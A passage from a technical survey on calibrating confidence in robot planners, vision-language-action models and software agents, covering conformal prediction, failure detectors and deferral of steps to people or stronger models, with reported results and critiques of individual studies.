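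The gain depends on the target, and seems to be smallest at the high targets a developer would choose when safety matters most. Recalibrated for 85%, the same trained models triggered requests for help on 3.7% of steps after ordinary fine-tuning and 1.0% with CoFineLLM. At 96%, only one point above the level used in training, the figures were 14.4% and 13.3%.

The 80 unfamiliar missions involved traffic cones, fire hydrants and cars, while the cut-off was still calibrated on missions with keys and balls. CoFineLLM halved the help rate and kept success above 95%. But the new grid was 3 by 5 cells, compared with 6 by 6 usable cells in the original, and the ordinarily trained model also completed more missions without help than it had in the familiar setting. The new missions were evidently easier, and a cut-off calibrated on hard cases tends to be overly cautious on easy ones. The experiment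 did not test the more dangerous case, in which a cut-off calibrated on easy missions is applied to hard ones. A small wheeled robot carried out some of the plans as a demonstration.

### What happens to the miscalibration

Studies of question answering find that many models' token probabilities poorly predict whether an answer is right. Robot planners that use such probabilities still meet their targets. These results are consistent once we account for how often the planners ask for help. Each pair of results below uses the same target and method but different models.

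| Test and target | Model | Success | Help |
|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo, kitchen plans, 85% | PaLM-2L | 87% | 67% of tasks |
| KnowNo, kitchen plans, 85% | GPT-3.5 | 87% | 86% of tasks |
| KnowNo, safety benchmark, 85% | GPT-4 Turbo | 84.5% | 77.5% of tasks |
| KnowNo, safety benchmark, 85% | GPT-3.5 | 84.5% | 94.0% of tasks |
| Grid missions, 95% | Gemma 3 1B, CoFineLLM | 98.7% | 9.7% of steps |
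| Grid missions, 95% | Gemma 3 1B, untrained | 100% | 100% of steps |

In the kitchen test, GPT-3.5 favoured the letters D and E and avoided A and B, regardless of what the options said. Since the program shuffles the options, this bias adds noise to the confidence signal. The cut-off compensated by admitting more options, and the success rate didn't change. On the safety benchmark, the weaker model asked for help on 88.5% of the unambiguous tasks, compared with 51.3% for GPT-4 Turbo. Conformal calibration made up for the faults in the confidence signal by asking a person for help more often, but it didn't fix them.

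Two equally overconfident planners can differ in how often they ask for help. Suppose both always give their top choice a probability of about 99%, but that choice is wrong in 20% of cases. When either planner is wrong, the right option gets 1%, so an 85% target forces the cut-off down to 1%. If the first planner gives no wrong option more than 0.1% when its top choice is right, those options fall below the cut-off, and it asks only in the 20% of cases where it would have been wrong. If the second planner gives some wrong option 1% even when its top choice is right, it asks every time.

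The two planners are almost equally badly calibrated, but only the second is useless. Uniform overconfidence does no harm, because the cut-off adjusts to it. Planners ask for help because their confidence does not separate correct actions from incorrect ones well. A planner's help rate at a fixed target is therefore a fairly direct measure of how good its confidence signal is, as long as the tasks are equally ambiguous.

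Miscalibration leads to more questions rather than more mistakes only while conditions match the calibration data. If conditions change and the model becomes more overconfident, the robot makes more mistakes.

### Harder kitchens and newer models

In *AmbiK*, Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues (2025) repeated the KnowNo experiment in text only, using KnowNo's 300 original kitchen tasks and a later version of GPT-3.5. The planner succeeded on 79% of tasks and asked for help on 80%. They consider this consistent with the original GPT-3.5 results, which were somewhat higher at 87% and 86%.

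AmbiK suggests that KnowNo may have done well because its tasks were simple, with three or four objects and one step. The AmbiK dataset has 1,000 pairs of longer kitchen tasks. The tasks in each pair differ only in whether one detail is clear. The dataset also sorts the vague tasks by why they are vague. For example, a robot should ask which of two mugs the user wants, but not whether to wash the vegetables before making a salad.

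On these tasks, all the methods did badly with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Llama models. Most planners asked either almost never or almost always, whatever the task type. Having the model label its single best answer "certain" or "uncertain" usually captured the user's intention better than the three conformal methods did. It is unclear how well the planners could distinguish between the two tasks in a pair. In the paper's text, nearly every method scores below 10% on that measure, but in its table KnowNo scores between 16% and 40% when one model both wrote and chose the options.

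The poor results show that a planner can pass a test built from short instructions and still be poor at detecting when a longer one requires a question. They do not show that the conformal guarantee failed, because Ivanova and colleagues counted how many keywords of the user's intention appeared in the prediction set, which the calibration does not control.

Most of these figures come from PaLM-2L, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo, which date from 2022 and 2023. A current model would probably choose the right step far more often. It is less clear that it would ask for help at better moments, since later training often pushes letter probabilities to extremes. Several recent commercial models no longer return those probabilities, so repeating KnowNo on them would require scoring each option by how often the model picks it. Ren and colleagues tried a version of this with 20 different prompts per decision.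 It worked well at moderate target success rates, but in some scenes the model never picked the right option, so that option scored zero and could not enter the prediction set at any useful cut-off.

### Robot teams and formal task languages

A team of five robots that can each take ten actions has 100,000 possible joint moves, too many to list as lettered choices. In *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction*, Wang, He and Kantaros (2024) have the robots choose one after another, with each choice based on those already made. Each robot gets its own prediction set, so a person can see which robot's choice is uncertain. When a set contains several actions, the team can first try a different order before asking a person for help. They report fewer requests for help than with a version of KnowNo that plans for the whole team at once, and the advantage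 grows with team size. The guarantee covers the whole mission but again assumes that every movement succeeds. *CommCP* (2026) applies conformal prediction to the communication between agents.

Other systems use the language model only to translate an instruction into temporal logic, a formal language that planning software can check. "Pick up the red box and place it in storage" becomes a formula stating that the robot will at some point hold the box and later put it down in storage. *ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds such formulas one symbol at a time. It prompts the model repeatedly for each symbol and uses the share of samples that give a particular symbol as the confidence in that symbol, which also works when the model's probabilities are unavailable.

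If the prediction set for a symbol contains several candidates, the system queries a second language model and keeps only the candidates that appear in both models' sets. It asks the user only if more than one remains. This reduced the share of formulas that required the user's help at least once from 36.5% to 4%. The reduction is plausible because many of the uncertainties concern how to write the formula, which a second model can resolve, though it could not determine which of two red boxes the user meant.

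In *SCP-NL2TL*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.2 to translate instructions into formulas. Even with 20 examples in the prompt, it got 48% of the formulas wrong. Their system returns one formula or none, and it limits the share of all instructions for which it returns a wrong formula. Its confidence signal combines the agreement among five translations with a check in which one model turns the formula back into English and another compares the result with the instruction.

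For one of the three logics tested, the system accepted 34.7% of instructions under a 10% error limit. By the paper's formulas, it would have accepted about 21% with an uninformative signal and about 62% with a perfect one, so this signal is useful but far from ideal. The limit is a share of all instructions, so if the system reaches it, 10 of every 34.7 accepted formulas are wrong, or 29%. For another logic, no threshold met the 10% limit, so the system declined every instruction.

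The same study shows why a coverage cut-off can fail in a system that returns a single answer. In KnowNo, a higher coverage requirement adds options to the set, so the robot asks more questions. When there is only one formula to accept or reject, a higher requirement loosens the cut-off, so the system accepts more formulas. On the most complex instructions, a rule calibrated for 95% coverage accepted wrong formulas for 48.5% of instructions, compared with 55.1% that were wrong before the rule was applied. The rule designed to limit accepted errors kept them to 1.2%, mostly by declining.

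The system also exceeded that limit when the difficulty of the instructions changed. With a threshold calibrated on instructions of medium complexity, it accepted wrong formulas for 12.3% of the most complex ones, against a limit of 10%. A filter that rejects unfamiliar-looking instructions before translation reduced this to 7.6%. When the threshold was calibrated on complex instructions and applied to medium ones, the error was 15.1% with or without the filter, because the medium instructions looked familiar enough to pass it.

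## Robot experiments with models that output motor commands

The planners in the previous section choose among written steps and leave the movement to other software. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and an instruction such as "put the wine bottle on the rack" and outputs the movements directly. KnowNo's method does not work for VLAs because there is no short list of steps to label with letters. A model that picks one of 256 values for each of seven dimensions of movement has about 72 quadrillion possible commands at each moment. Many of them would work equally well, and a person could not usefully choose between them.

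Researchers estimate how likely the robot is to complete the whole task. They learn the true outcome only when the task ends, but a useful warning has to come before the robot breaks something.

### Confidence from action probabilities

Some VLAs represent movements as tokens, so their output includes token probabilities. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zollo and Zemel, 2025) averages the probabilities of the chosen values across all dimensions of the movement. If a model assigns its choice a probability of 0.9 in six dimensions and 0.3 for wrist rotation, its confidence is 0.81. Training fits these probabilities to the next movement in a demonstration, so 0.81 does not necessarily mean an 81% chance of completing the task.

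They tested four models on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks, and measured confidence before the robot's first movement. Including compressed versions of one model, they tested 22 combinations of model and task set, with 500 trials each. The table shows four of these combinations. The last column gives the Brier score for always stating the model's own success rate as its confidence.

| Model and task set | Success | ECE | Brier score | Score for always stating success rate |
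|---|---|---|---|---|
| MolmoAct, Object | 93.6% | 0.046 | 0.062 | 0.060 |
| OpenVLA, Spatial | 82.8% | 0.088 | 0.150 | 0.142 |
| UniVLA, Spatial | 97.2% | 0.162 | 0.064 | 0.027 |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 53.2% | 0.381 | 0.398 | 0.249 |

OpenVLA and MolmoAct were better calibrated on the task sets where they succeeded more often, partly because their average confidence was closer to their success rate on those sets. The pattern was weaker for UniVLA and NORA, whose tokens represent compressed movements instead of single dimensions.

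In all 22 combinations, the Brier score was worse than it would have been if the prediction had always been the success rate. The raw probabilities were of little use before the robot moved, though recalibration might recover some information.

*SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) tested how well action probabilities rank runs when measured over the whole run, not just its start. For OpenVLA on LIBERO-10, four measures based on token probabilities had AUROCs between 0.44 and 0.54, close to chance. The measures did somewhat better for π0-FAST in simulation, but were again close to chance when it controlled a real arm.

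### Changes during a task

Confidence becomes more informative once the robot has started a task. In six tests with OpenVLA, Zollo and Zemel found that calibration improved sharply until about halfway through a run, then levelled off or got worse. The difference in average confidence between successful and failed runs also tended to be largest around the middle.

The late decline occurs because the model may have high confidence in its next movement even after the robot has knocked over the wine bottle and the task can no longer succeed. Zollo and Zemel found the halfway point from the final length of each run, which isn't available until the run ends. A monitor on a real robot would have to estimate progress another way.

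### Prompt ensembles and action-wise Platt scaling

The confidence of a vision-language-action model (VLA) can depend on how a person words the instruction. Zollo and Zemel had a language model write 20 paraphrases of each instruction and averaged the VLA's confidence over them, while the robot still followed the original wording. Averaging lowered OpenVLA's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.088 to 0.053 on the Spatial tasks, from 0.060 to 0.036 on Object and from 0.151 to 0.116 on Goal. ECE on the Spatial tasks changed little for the other three models, going from 0.099 to 0.092 for NORA, from 0.162 to 0.157 for UniVLA and from 0.113 to 0.114 for MolmoAct.

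The Brier score improved much less, for example from 0.150 to 0.145 for OpenVLA on Spatial. Averaging therefore brought confidence closer to the overall success rate but did little to help identify which runs would fail.

Their second repair adjusts each dimension of movement separately. The gripper opens or closes in nearly every demonstration, whereas a large turn of the wrist may be rare, so the same probability can mean different things. In their tests, ECE differed by up to a factor of two between dimensions. Ordinary Platt scaling fits one curve to the averaged confidence. Action-wise Platt scaling fits a curve to each dimension's probability and then averages the results:

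confidence = (1/D) × Σ σ(α_d × p_d + β_d).

Here D is the number of dimensions, p_d is the probability of the chosen value in dimension d, and σ is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. The labelled runs determine α_d and β_d. Unlike ordinary Platt scaling, this method can change the ranking of runs, so it could also improve discrimination.

Zollo and Zemel fitted the curves on 100 runs, tested them on the other 400, and repeated this for 1,000 random splits. The action-wise version consistently had a lower ECE than ordinary Platt scaling, by almost 20% in some cases. It only works with a model that outputs a probability for each dimension, which rules out UniVLA and NORA. All these results come from simulation, on tasks like those the models were trained on.

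### Likeness to successful demonstrations

Many recent VLAs have no action probabilities to read because they use flow matching, which refines random noise step by step into a smooth movement. *VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates confidence from the model's internal activations. It first measures how closely a situation resembles successful demonstrations, then converts that measure into a probability of success.

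For the first stage, a program labels every moment in the demonstrations with 64 random coin flips, each +1 or −1. A small network learns to predict the flips from the VLA's activations, the robot's physical state and the step number. If a situation occurs n times with different flips, the best prediction is their average, which has an expected mean square of 1/n. That is 1 for a situation that occurs once and 0.01 for one that occurs 100 times, so an output with a large mean square indicates an unfamiliar situation. The network needs the step number because an open gripper is normal before a grasp but suspicious after the robot should have lifted something.

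The second stage takes the average or maximum of these scores so far and fits an ordinary Platt curve to labelled successes and failures. Successful demonstrations are plentiful because developers already use them to train the robot. Examples of failure are needed only to fit the curve's two parameters.

The table compares methods on π0.5, a flow-matching model, about halfway through runs on three LIBERO task sets.

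| Method | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always stating the success rate | 0.017 | 0.094 | 0.50 |
| DeepSVDD, another likeness score | 0.057 | 0.096 | 0.57 |
| Linear predictor trained on outcomes | 0.056 | 0.072 | 0.73 |
| VLAConf | 0.062 | 0.068 | 0.88 |

VLAConf had the highest ECE and by far the best ranking, but the timing of the comparison probably makes its ranking look better than it is. Huang and colleagues define a successful run's halfway point by when the robot first succeeds. Failed LIBERO runs continue to the time limit, so their halfway point tends to come later. VLAConf uses the highest score so far and receives the step number, and both can make a longer run look less familiar. Gu and colleagues point out that a detector could perfectly separate failed LIBERO runs from successful ones just by counting time, so they score all runs of a task at the same moment.

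Two other results fit this explanation. Removing the step number worsened VLAConf's Brier score for π0.5 at the halfway point from 0.067 to 0.088, although the step number also carries real information about the stage of the task. Before the first movement, when run length cannot matter, VLAConf scored 0.082, slightly worse than the score of about 0.079 from always stating the success rate.

Huang and colleagues also changed the objects, layouts, lighting and camera positions. On LIBERO-Pro, one set of changed tasks, OpenVLA-OFT's Brier score halfway through a run was 0.045 with VLAConf and 0.165 with the prompt ensemble. On LIBERO-Plus, another set, the scores were 0.033 and 0.175. The two methods were almost equal on both sets before the first movement, so VLAConf's advantage again appears only where run length could have affected the scores. They also refitted the Platt curve on labelled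 runs from each changed set. A robot that meets new conditions without such labels might do worse.

On a physical arm, VLAConf's Brier scores were 0.053 for placing a cup, 0.155 for putting a toy duck into a cooker and 0.271 for folding a towel. Huang and colleagues conclude that the signal remains informative on real robots. But using each task's overall success rate as the confidence for every attempt would have scored 0.038, 0.153 and 0.250, slightly better on all three tasks. The 151 trials therefore do not show that VLAConf could predict which attempts would fail.

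### False alarms and late warnings

A failure detector raises an alarm when a risk score passes a threshold. Developers often set the threshold by applying conformal prediction to successful runs, which guarantees a limit on the rate of false alarms but not on the rate of missed failures.

SAFE trains a small network on a vision-language-action model's activations from successful and failed runs, then tests whether the network can detect failures on tasks outside its training data. On a real robot arm, its AUROC was 0.87 on familiar tasks and 0.64 on new ones. The false alarm rate was close to the chosen level on two of five benchmarks and above it on the other three. Gu and colleagues attribute the excess to calibrating on one group of tasks and testing on another, which breaks the assumption that calibration and test data are exchangeable.

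With π0-FAST on LIBERO, at a nominal false-alarm rate of 15%, the detector flagged 40% of failures after only the first time step, well before a person watching the video thought the robot needed help. Warnings this early probably reflect how difficult the situation looks, since the robot has hardly had time to make a mistake. Other failures were hard to anticipate because the robot was doing well until it ran out of time.

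*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) combines two signals that require no examples of failure. The first measures how far the model's activations are from those on its training data. The second compares successive plans. A VLA plans a series of movements, carries out the first few and then plans again. If the new plan repeatedly contradicts the unused part of the old one, something is probably wrong. The system raises an alarm when either signal passes its threshold. It adds only 1 to 3 milliseconds to each planning step, whereas methods that sample 32 plans were too slow for real-time use.

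They tested this on two models and six real tasks, with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%.

| Task | X-VLA: failures caught | X-VLA: false alarms | π0.5: failures caught | π0.5: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 52% | 0% | 82% | 14% |
| Drawer | 96% | 7% | 69% | 33% |
| Kitchen | 100% | 14% | 89% | 12% |
| Stack T | 89% | 0% | 66% | 0% |
| Mixer | 92% | 17% | 33% | 0% |

The table omits the sixth task, Cups, because the paper gives identical figures for both models in every entry, which looks like a copying error.

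The false-alarm rates miss the nominal 5% for several reasons. Each signal has its own 5% threshold, so together they can produce false alarms in up to 10% of successful runs. With only 20 calibration runs, the conformal rule sets the threshold at the largest score among them, so a single odd run can make the detector far too lenient. The test samples are also small. Outside the calibration runs, X-VLA succeeded in only about 2% of its attempts at Stack T, so the 0% false-alarm rate there is almost meaningless.

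The activation signal usually warned earlier, while the plan signal was more accurate but slower because it needs repeated contradictions. Both can miss a robot that is consistently wrong, such as one that ignores the instruction throughout. Seligmann and colleagues warn that the system gives no formal safety guarantee and cannot be the only safeguard for robots working near people.

### Predicting a person's next action

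A robot that shares a workspace with people also has to anticipate what they will do. In *Decision-Aware Uncertainty Evaluation*, Du, Bowman and colleagues (2026) gave short first-person clips from two kitchen datasets to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model that accepts video. The model listed the ten most likely next actions and stated its confidence in each. The researchers repeated this five times per clip and combined the lists in three ways: by agreement, by agreement weighted by stated confidence, and by fitting a single ranking to all the pairwise orderings in the lists.

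The top prediction was right for about 16% of clips in one dataset and 3% in the other. A single list had an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.25, and combining five lists raised it to between 0.60 and 0.70. Sample agreement worked well on science and mathematics questions, but here the model often repeated the same wrong guess.

Du and colleagues then simulated a robot that acts only when confidence in the top prediction passes a threshold. Pairwise ranking best separated right from wrong predictions as the threshold rose, but its confidence in top predictions was the worst calibrated, so a developer would have to tune the threshold on labelled clips. Low accuracy is the larger obstacle. If at most 10% of the robot's actions may be wrong, even a confidence score that ranked every right prediction above every wrong one would let it act on only 18% of clips in the first dataset and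 about 3% in the second.

In one example, a person was about to close a fridge and the threshold was 0.39. The choice of method changed which actions passed. With a single list, none did. Agreement left three candidates, including the right one, so the robot could ask. The weighted version left only the right action, while the pairwise ranking left only a wrong one.

### Experiments that act on the signal

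Most of these studies score confidence without using it to control a robot. Gu et al. and Seligmann et al. evaluated their detectors without interrupting any runs, and Du et al. used no robot. Zollo and Zemel illustrate a rule that would stop the robot when it is close to an object and the model's confidence is unusually low for that stage of the task. In one example, the rule would have stopped the robot before it knocked over a wine bottle, but in another it would have interrupted a run that went on to succeed.

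Zollo and Zemel describe a system by Yuan and colleagues (2026) that decides whether to act, ask a question or request help with the movement itself. *FailSafe* (Lin, Duan and colleagues, 2025) aims to help robots recover from failures without a person. It generates examples of failures together with corrective movements, and checks that each correction leads to a completed task.

Huang and colleagues tested handing over control in 300 simulated runs on LIBERO-Goal. When VLAConf's risk score was high, a stronger expert model, rather than a person, took over from π0.5 for up to four short series of movements, then gave control back.

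| When the expert helped | Runs with help | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 88.7% |
| Random runs | 9% | 89.7% |
| At a fixed time | 9% | 91.0% |
| DeepSVDD score | 10% | 93.0% |
| VLAConf score | 10% | 94.7% |
| VLAConf score | 30% | 92.0% |
| At a fixed time | 27% | 94.0% |
| Always | 100% | 92.3% |

With VLAConf, 30 handovers produced 18 more successes than no help. More help did not improve results, perhaps because an unnecessary handover can disrupt a run that is going well. At a help rate of around 30%, a simple timer did slightly better than VLAConf, but the margins of error overlap.

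A working robot also could not directly reproduce the 10% result. The researchers recorded every run to the end without help, then chose which runs would get help by ranking them by their highest risk score. A robot has to decide during the run, when a higher score may still come. A fairer test would set the threshold using earlier runs, then measure success and the help rate on new ones.

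## Software agents that hand steps to a stronger model

A software agent can defer to a person, as robots usually do, or hand a difficult step to a larger, more expensive model. These agents search the web, edit code or operate other programs, often over dozens of steps. An agent that rarely defers may fail because of one early mistake, but deferring constantly has little advantage over using the larger model from the start.

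### How uncertainty accumulates over a task

Suppose a task has 20 steps, each with a 98% chance of success, and one failed step ruins the task. If the steps are independent, the agent completes the task with probability 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. With 50 steps, this falls to 36%.

Correlation between errors changes the share of runs that succeed, even if each step still succeeds 98% of the time. If all the errors fell in the same few runs, 98% of runs would succeed. If no run had more than one error, only 60% would. Lin and colleagues measured the effect with Qwen3.5-9B on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, counting a step as correct if it did not take the agent further from its goal. Multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps gives 49%, but the agent got through 20 steps without an error 62% of the time.

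An agent also completes more tasks if it can recover from errors. If it repairs half of its errors, the chance of a lasting error falls to 1% per step, and it completes 82% of 20-step tasks. If it can repair every error except those at two irreversible steps, such as sending an email, it completes 96%. Deferral is therefore most useful just before an irreversible step, even if the agent is no less confident there than elsewhere.

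However, repairing an error uses up steps, and the ALFWorld runs were limited to 50. After their first error, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B got back to their earlier distance from the goal in about 60% of runs, but they completed the task in only 10% and 8%, respectively. Lin and colleagues attribute the low completion rates to the steps spent undoing the damage. Hard tasks may also cause more errors and more failures, so the errors may explain only part of the failures.

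### From step scores to a score for the task

The simplest score for a whole task is the product of the confidences at each step. Small overstatements at each step make it far too high. If an agent states 98% confidence at each of 20 steps but is right 95% of the time, the product is 67%, while the real chance of success is 36% if the steps are independent. In a test by Lin and colleagues with chains of four questions, expected calibration errors (ECEs) of 0.16 to 0.20 for single answers rose to between 0.36 and 0.53 for whole chains. Correlated errors make the product too low instead, but a developer can't count on the two effects cancelling out.

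Other methods weight each step by how critical the situation is, or treat the run as a series of states and calculate the chance that it ends in success. Holistic Trajectory Calibration fits a simple model to features of the whole run. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared simpler summaries of stated confidence in web research tasks, including the average, the minimum and the last value. The last value predicted failure best, but it is available only after the run ends.

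Lin and colleagues compared three signals that are available at every step and so could be used for a warning during the run. The table gives each signal's AUROC for predicting whether the run would succeed.

| Model and task | Stated chance of success | Product of step confidences | Number of steps so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA questions | 0.591 | 0.630 | 0.562 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 0.533 | 0.732 | 0.755 |
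| Llama 3.1 8B, ALFWorld | 0.293 | 0.662 | 0.768 |

On ALFWorld, counting steps worked best because failed runs last longer, as in the LIBERO robot tests. But a step count gives every run at the same step the same score, so it can't be used to tell which of them needs help. Llama's stated chance of success tended to be higher in runs that failed. With Gemini 3.1 Pro on HotpotQA, both confidence signals ranked runs better than the step count did.

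Calibration also changed during the run. Qwen3.5-9B's confidence in success was 12 points too low over the first ten steps and 42 points too high over the last ten. An agent with a fixed threshold would therefore defer too often at the start and too rarely near the end.

### Deferring single actions

*ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii et al., 2026) pairs a small model with a large one. At each step, the small model writes out its reasoning, then picks one action from a list of commands in a second call. The program computes an uncertainty score from that action's token probabilities. If the score is above a threshold, the large model reasons from scratch and its action replaces the small model's.

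To set the threshold, the researchers ran the small model alone on 100 tasks and chose the value that would have triggered five large-model calls per task. This requires no labels, but it sets only the approximate number of calls and doesn't guarantee a success rate. On ALFWorld, the small model deferred 3.6 times per task rather than five, or on about 15% of steps, partly because the large model's actions change the situations the small model faces afterwards.

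The table shows results for Qwen3-80B as the small model and GPT-5.2 as the large one. MiniGrid is a small grid world in which the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The uncertainty score is the average negative log-probability of the action's tokens. The costs cover 400 tasks.

| Method | ALFWorld success | ALFWorld cost | MiniGrid success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 68.3% | $9.22 | 85.5% |
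| Random deferral | 77.0% | $14.15 | 93.0% |
| Deferral by uncertainty | 80.8% | $16.25 | 95.0% |
| Large model alone | 78.3% | about $45 | 99.0% |

On ALFWorld, uncertainty-based deferral matched the large model's performance for a little over a third of the cost, though it cost 76% more than the small model alone. On MiniGrid, it performed worse than GPT-5.2. Most of the improvement came from using the large model at all, since random deferral achieved about 70% of the gain on ALFWorld and nearly 80% on MiniGrid. The margins of error for the two methods overlap on ALFWorld, but uncertainty-based deferral did better than random deferral in all eight combinations of models and environments, so the uncertainty signal probably helps.

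Uncertainty in the action text distinguished sensible steps from bad ones better than uncertainty in the reasoning text. GPT-5.2 labelled 2,411 of the small model's ALFWorld steps as sensible or not, and three measures based on token probabilities had AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.71 on the action and 0.60 to 0.68 on the reasoning. This is probably because the action must match a listed command exactly, so low token probabilities mean that several commands were plausible to the model. In free text, they may only mean that there were several ways to phrase the same thought. However, as with lettered answers after step-by-step reasoning, the uncertainty score for the action may stay low if the reasoning strongly supports a wrong action.

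On ALFWorld, most calls to the large model came late in the task because the small model became more uncertain as its situation worsened. This is a weakness because late calls cost more, since the prompt includes the whole history, and leave the large model fewer steps to recover.

### Escalating in the middle of an answer

Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, proposes a way to escalate to a stronger model before the small model has finished writing. After every token, a program updates its estimate of the chance that the finished answer will be right. Each update depends on how common that token's level of uncertainty is in right and wrong answers, as measured on labelled examples. Suppose the estimate is 60%, which is odds of 3 to 2, and the next token's level of uncertainty is three times as common in wrong answers as in right ones. The odds fall to 1 to 2, and the estimate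 to 33%.

Once the answer is complete, the rule is the same as for any helper who can be wrong. The system should escalate if the estimate is below

q − γ/L,

where q is the large model's chance of being right, γ the cost of escalating and L the cost of a wrong answer. With q = 0.90, γ = 0.15 and L = 1, the threshold is 75%.

Earlier in the answer, waiting for more evidence can be better than escalating immediately. Suppose the estimate is 60% and one token remains. Escalating now has an expected loss of 0.25, made up of 0.15 for the call and 0.10 for the large model's possible error. Generating the last token adds 0.002 to the loss and will move the estimate to either 90% or 30%, with equal probability. At 90% the small model should answer, with an expected loss of 0.10. At 30% it should escalate, with an expected loss of 0.25. The expected loss from waiting is therefore 0.177, including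 the token, so waiting is better even though 60% is below the final threshold.

The optimal stopping rule repeats this comparison backwards from the last token to the first. Shaikh proves that if the tokens' signals are independent given whether the answer is right, the rule is a threshold on the running estimate, and that threshold can change from token to token. In a simulation with 40 tokens, the threshold stayed between 2% and 8% until it jumped to 75% at the end. This rule escalated 40% of tasks and got 96.0% right, while a rule that ignored the value of waiting escalated 68% and got 93.4% right.

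The benefit of escalating depends on how accurate the running estimate is. For a decision at the break-even threshold, Shaikh proves that errors in the estimate add at most the cost of a wrong answer times the average gap between the estimate and the true chance given the same evidence. If a wrong answer costs $10 and the average gap is 5 percentage points, the added cost is at most 50 cents per task. Escalation is sure to save money if this added cost is less than the savings from an exact estimate. A low ECE doesn't show that this condition holds, because ECE does not detect grouping loss. When Shaikh made 30% of the simulated failures look like successes, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the system escalated less often even though it needed more help.

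Shaikh also tested a simpler version, with one fixed threshold, on 257 short programming tasks. The small model, Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, solved 62.3% of them, and the large model, the 7B version, solved 80.9%. With a threshold of 50%, the system escalated 37% of the tasks, on average 29% of the way through the answer, and solved 74.7%. Escalating the same share at random should solve about 69%.

The system generated slightly fewer tokens than the small model alone because it abandoned many answers early. Waiting for every answer to finish before escalating took 41% more tokens than the small model alone to reach 75%. These counts weight tokens from the 7B and 1.5B models equally, so they understate the compute used by escalation. The optimal stopping rule itself has been tested only in simulation.

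### Warnings that come in time

A warning is useful only if it comes early enough to rescue the task. Li and colleagues tested how early in a run confidence signals become informative, using five open-weight models on web research and expert questions. Stated confidence at the last step had an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through the run, no signal exceeded 0.60, and 90% of the way through, all were still below 0.70.

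They attribute this to changes of direction. One agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% over several searches, and it found the right person at the next step. The low confidence applied to searches it was about to abandon. On the BrowseComp benchmark, 87% of runs contained at least one such change. Confidence tracked success more closely after the last change, but the run was also nearer its end by then, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the two effects.

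Confidence was more informative halfway through command-line tasks, with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.78. Li and colleagues suggest that early mistakes matter more in these tasks because commands change files, whereas a failed web search has no lasting effect.

Such figures may partly reflect how hard the task is rather than how the run is going. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two programming tasks that an agent attempted ten times each. The agent solved one task nine times and the other once. A predictor that uses only these success rates has an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 runs, but 0.50 within each task, because it can't distinguish successful from failed attempts at the same task.

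They therefore compared successful and failed runs of the same task by the same model. For Llama 3 models on programming tasks, a predictor based on the agent's behaviour had an AUROC of 0.54 after five turns and 0.65 after twenty. For Qwen3-Coder, it stayed at about 0.50. Predictors that read the model's internal activations were also weak early on. When they replayed recorded runs with a fixed token budget, stopping unpromising runs early increased the number of solved tasks only if the AUROC within tasks was at least 0.84 to 0.93.

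That requirement applies to stopping a run to use the tokens elsewhere. When a system chooses between models, an estimate of the task's difficulty can also be useful, because a hard task may be worth giving to the stronger model regardless of how the current attempt is going. But the system can often estimate difficulty from the task description, before the small model starts.

*TRACER* (2026) reports much earlier warnings. Its score combines signals from the agent and the user in simulated customer service conversations. With two Gemini 2.5 models, the score typically passed its failure threshold within the first 3.3% to 12.5% of the run, while other measures often took 25% to 60%. Like the earliest alarms in the robot experiments, these warnings may mostly reflect the task's difficulty. On the same benchmark, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that the failure rate of other attempts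 at a task predicted whether the current run would fail with a median AUROC of 0.855, without using any information from that run.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite a system that reduces token use by 15% to 20% by restarting unpromising runs early, with false alarms in 5% of cases. It is trained partly on pairs of successful and failed runs of the same task, which should help it learn to recognize more than how difficult a task is. They also cite a study in which a monitor predicted failure well but lowered the success rate, because its interventions disrupted runs that would have succeeded.

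For web research, Li and colleagues recommend letting the agent finish and restarting it if its final confidence is low. Of the finished runs flagged at a confidence threshold of 80%, 95% had failed, but these were only 46% of all failures. Of the runs flagged halfway through, 68% failed, hardly more than the overall failure rate of 62%. For a similar number of steps, restarting after completion was also more accurate than making the agent reconsider whenever its confidence dropped during the run. An operator could instead hand the finished run to a stronger model, but Li and colleagues did not test this.

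Waiting until the end works for searches because they leave no lasting effects. An agent that sends payments or deletes files needs a check before each of these actions, and the evidence on early warnings suggests the check shouldn't depend on the agent's confidence alone.

### When the stronger model fails too

The rule for helpers who can be wrong implies that a threshold on the small model's confidence is enough to decide when to hand over a step if the large model's advantage shrinks steadily as that confidence rises. This condition holds, for example, if the large model is equally reliable on every step.

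Small and large models often fail on the same tasks. In Shaikh's programming test, the large model solved 81% of all tasks but only 54 of the 97 (56%) that the small model got wrong. Even with perfect choices about when to escalate, the two models could have solved at most 83.3% of the tasks. A developer who assumes that the large model will solve 81% of the small model's failures will overestimate the benefit of deferral.

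A confidence threshold can still be the right rule for escalation when the small and large models share failures. If, at every confidence level, the large model solves 56% of the cases the small model gets wrong, the least confident cases are still the best ones to escalate. A threshold fails if most of the lowest-confidence cases are ones neither model can solve. The system should then escalate cases of middling confidence and send the lowest-confidence ones to a person or decline them.

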